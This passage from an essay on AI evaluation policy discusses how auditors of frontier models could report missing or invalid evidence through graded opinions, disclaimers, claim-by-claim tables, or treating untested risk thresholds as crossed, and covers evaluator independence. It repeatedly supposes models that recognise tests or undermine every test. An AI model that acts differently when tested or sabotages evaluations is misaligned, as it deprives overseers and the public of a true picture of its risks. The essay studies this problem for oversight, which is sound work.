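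A more practical rule would treat a gap as material if the missing result could plausibly have shown that the model had crossed a threshold. It would work only where developers have set thresholds. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk when it released Claude Opus 4.6, although its cyber tests had stopped being informative.

Finally, the criteria are not settled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it examined did not identify the intended auditor, and about two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more closely than formal audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced a universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for the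 most advanced models.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the developer's own safety policy as her criteria. The opinion then shows whether the developer followed its policy, but not whether the policy was strict enough. Facebook's auditors had the same difficulty when the company used its own definition of "frequently" in the Digital Services Act.

### Whether two evaluators would agree

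Evaluators would probably agree on which opinion to give if a single test environment was broken, or if a model had undermined every test. They would disagree more about cases in between, such as a model that recognised only the loss-of-control scenarios. Graded opinions could still be useful despite this disagreement, as they are in financial auditing, where auditors set very different materiality thresholds. But auditors at least share the accounting rules, a definition of "pervasive" and decades of worked examples.

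Calculation can remove some of the disagreement. Solozobov's method scores records automatically, so anyone who runs his software on the same records should get the same number. In an artificial example, his release check blocked a run that scored 0.542 and passed a better-documented version that scored 0.667. A cutoff of 0.7 would have blocked both, so evaluators still need judgement to choose the cutoff. The score also measures how well someone recorded the run, which is only part of what an evaluator needs to know.

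### Disclaimers that everyone receives

If the most capable models routinely recognise tests, evaluators may have to disclaim an opinion on nearly all of them. Readers could start to ignore the disclaimers, much as Congress keeps funding the Department of Defense, which has received one for every fiscal year since 2018. Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. An outcome with probability *p* carries this much information, in bits:

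log₂(1 ÷ p)

A disclaimer provides 1 bit of information if half of all reports contain one, but only about 0.07 bits if 95% do. When 95% of reports have one, a report without a disclaimer would provide more than 4 bits. This would reward developers that found a way to make their models testable, but it would also tempt evaluators to lower their standards to give developers better grades.

Describing limitations in prose has the same weakness. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 already acknowledged limitations, usually in general terms. A routine disclaimer of opinion would at least accurately describe the state of the evidence. Separate grades for each area would also help, because evaluators might be unable to get valid results from any loss-of-control test of a model but still be able to test its biology skills.

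### Evaluators whom developers can replace

Brundage and colleagues summarize the current situation as "Evaluators depend on company goodwill". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". Where no law requires an assessment, the developer usually decides when one is appropriate and who should do it, so it can respond to a disclaimer of opinion by choosing a different evaluator next time.

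*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that AI auditing lacks safeguards against such opinion shopping, whereas financial auditing has strong, long-established rules on independence. Even those rules have sometimes failed. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, which gave the firm a strong motive to keep Enron satisfied.

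The small number of leading AI developers makes independence harder still. In other fields, a client typically counts as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would receive 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or could take on other work to stay below the usual one.

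Fixed grades would add to this pressure, because "Disclaimer of Opinion" at the top of a report is more embarrassing for a developer than a paragraph on page 119, and gives the developer more reason to replace the evaluator who wrote it. But fixed grades would also give the evaluator a defence if she is bound by a standard. She could answer that the rules required the disclaimer and that any competent rival would have given the same one, although this defence fails if her rivals follow no standard.

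An evaluator who was the only one to adopt grades would therefore take most of the risk. If all evaluators adopted them together, or a law required them, the grades could protect her. The standard contract terms that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, as would the kind of law Fortune supports. The premise that evaluators can give unwelcome grades without being punished is currently the weakest of the four.

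### A claim-by-claim table

An evaluator could report on each claim separately and give no overall opinion. Palia and colleagues propose a record that links one version of a product and one limited claim to one decision. A reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the claim, partially supports it, does not support it, contradicts it or leaves it indeterminate. Each record ends with a sentence in a fixed form that states what the evidence does not establish, the recommended action, and what would trigger a new review. Reviewers would still have to use prescribed wording, but they would not have to decide whether a gap is pervasive.

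*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows how such a record can treat missing evidence. It examines claims that compressed models (smaller versions of existing models) perform as well as the originals. Five of the 16 eligible claims could not be assessed numerically, and the paper gives one main reason for each. Four lacked a necessary input, such as the sample size or a baseline for comparison. The fifth concerned a quantity that the chosen method could not score.

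One of the five had an estimated sample of 728, just short of the 742 that the calculation would have required. The researchers said they excluded it because the baseline was missing, and without a baseline they could not have done the calculation with a sample of any size. Had they not given this reason, a reader might have suspected them of excluding an inconvenient near miss.

A table also lets evaluators report results that the ban on piecemeal opinions would make them withhold. Errors in one part of a company's accounts easily spread to others, but biology and cyber results are less closely connected. If a model's test awareness affected only the loss-of-control scenarios, an evaluator would have little reason to withhold sound biology results.

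However, a reader with 30 separate records still has to combine them. Palia and colleagues set no universal threshold for acceptable risk, but they require the record to state the rule behind the decision and name the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty. This suits a company deciding about its own product better than a customer deciding whether to rely on the developer's claim. Palia and colleagues also warn of "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for filling in the record rather than for reasoning well.

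### Treating an untested threshold as crossed

A developer could instead follow a rule of treating any threshold without an adequate test as crossed and applying the safeguards for it. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, as the three-verdict scheme for scientific claims does. The developer gains nothing by refusing access or cancelling an awkward test, and the safeguards apply without anyone having to write an opinion first.

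The rule can be expensive. Suppose again that safeguards cost 1 million and would prevent 50 million of harm if a model had crossed a threshold. If a test fails to run on a small model that has only a 0.1% chance of having crossed it, the rule makes the developer spend 1 million to prevent an expected 50,000 of harm:

0.001 × 50,000,000 = 50,000

It also assumes that adequate safeguards exist. If a model recognises every test, the developer must treat all its thresholds as crossed, including any for which it lacks adequate safeguards. The developer would then have to withhold the model until someone invented a better test, and under commercial pressure it might abandon the rule before then.

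The invented report shows how the three approaches differ.

| Approach | One cyber environment is unavailable | The model recognises every test |
|---|---|---|
| Graded opinion | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
| Claim-by-claim table | Cyber evidence partially supports the claim, and the rest supports it | Evidence is indeterminate in all four areas |
| Untested threshold counts as crossed | Depends on whether eight of the ten cyber tests are enough | Safeguards for all four thresholds |

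The entry about the eight cyber tests points to a gap in the rule, which a developer could escape by running a weak test and declaring the threshold tested. Someone has to judge whether the evidence was adequate, and a grade or a claim-by-claim table records that judgement. The rule therefore works better as a response to an evaluator's finding than as a replacement for one. Similarly, the SEC refuses a company's accounts only after an auditor has disclaimed an opinion on them.
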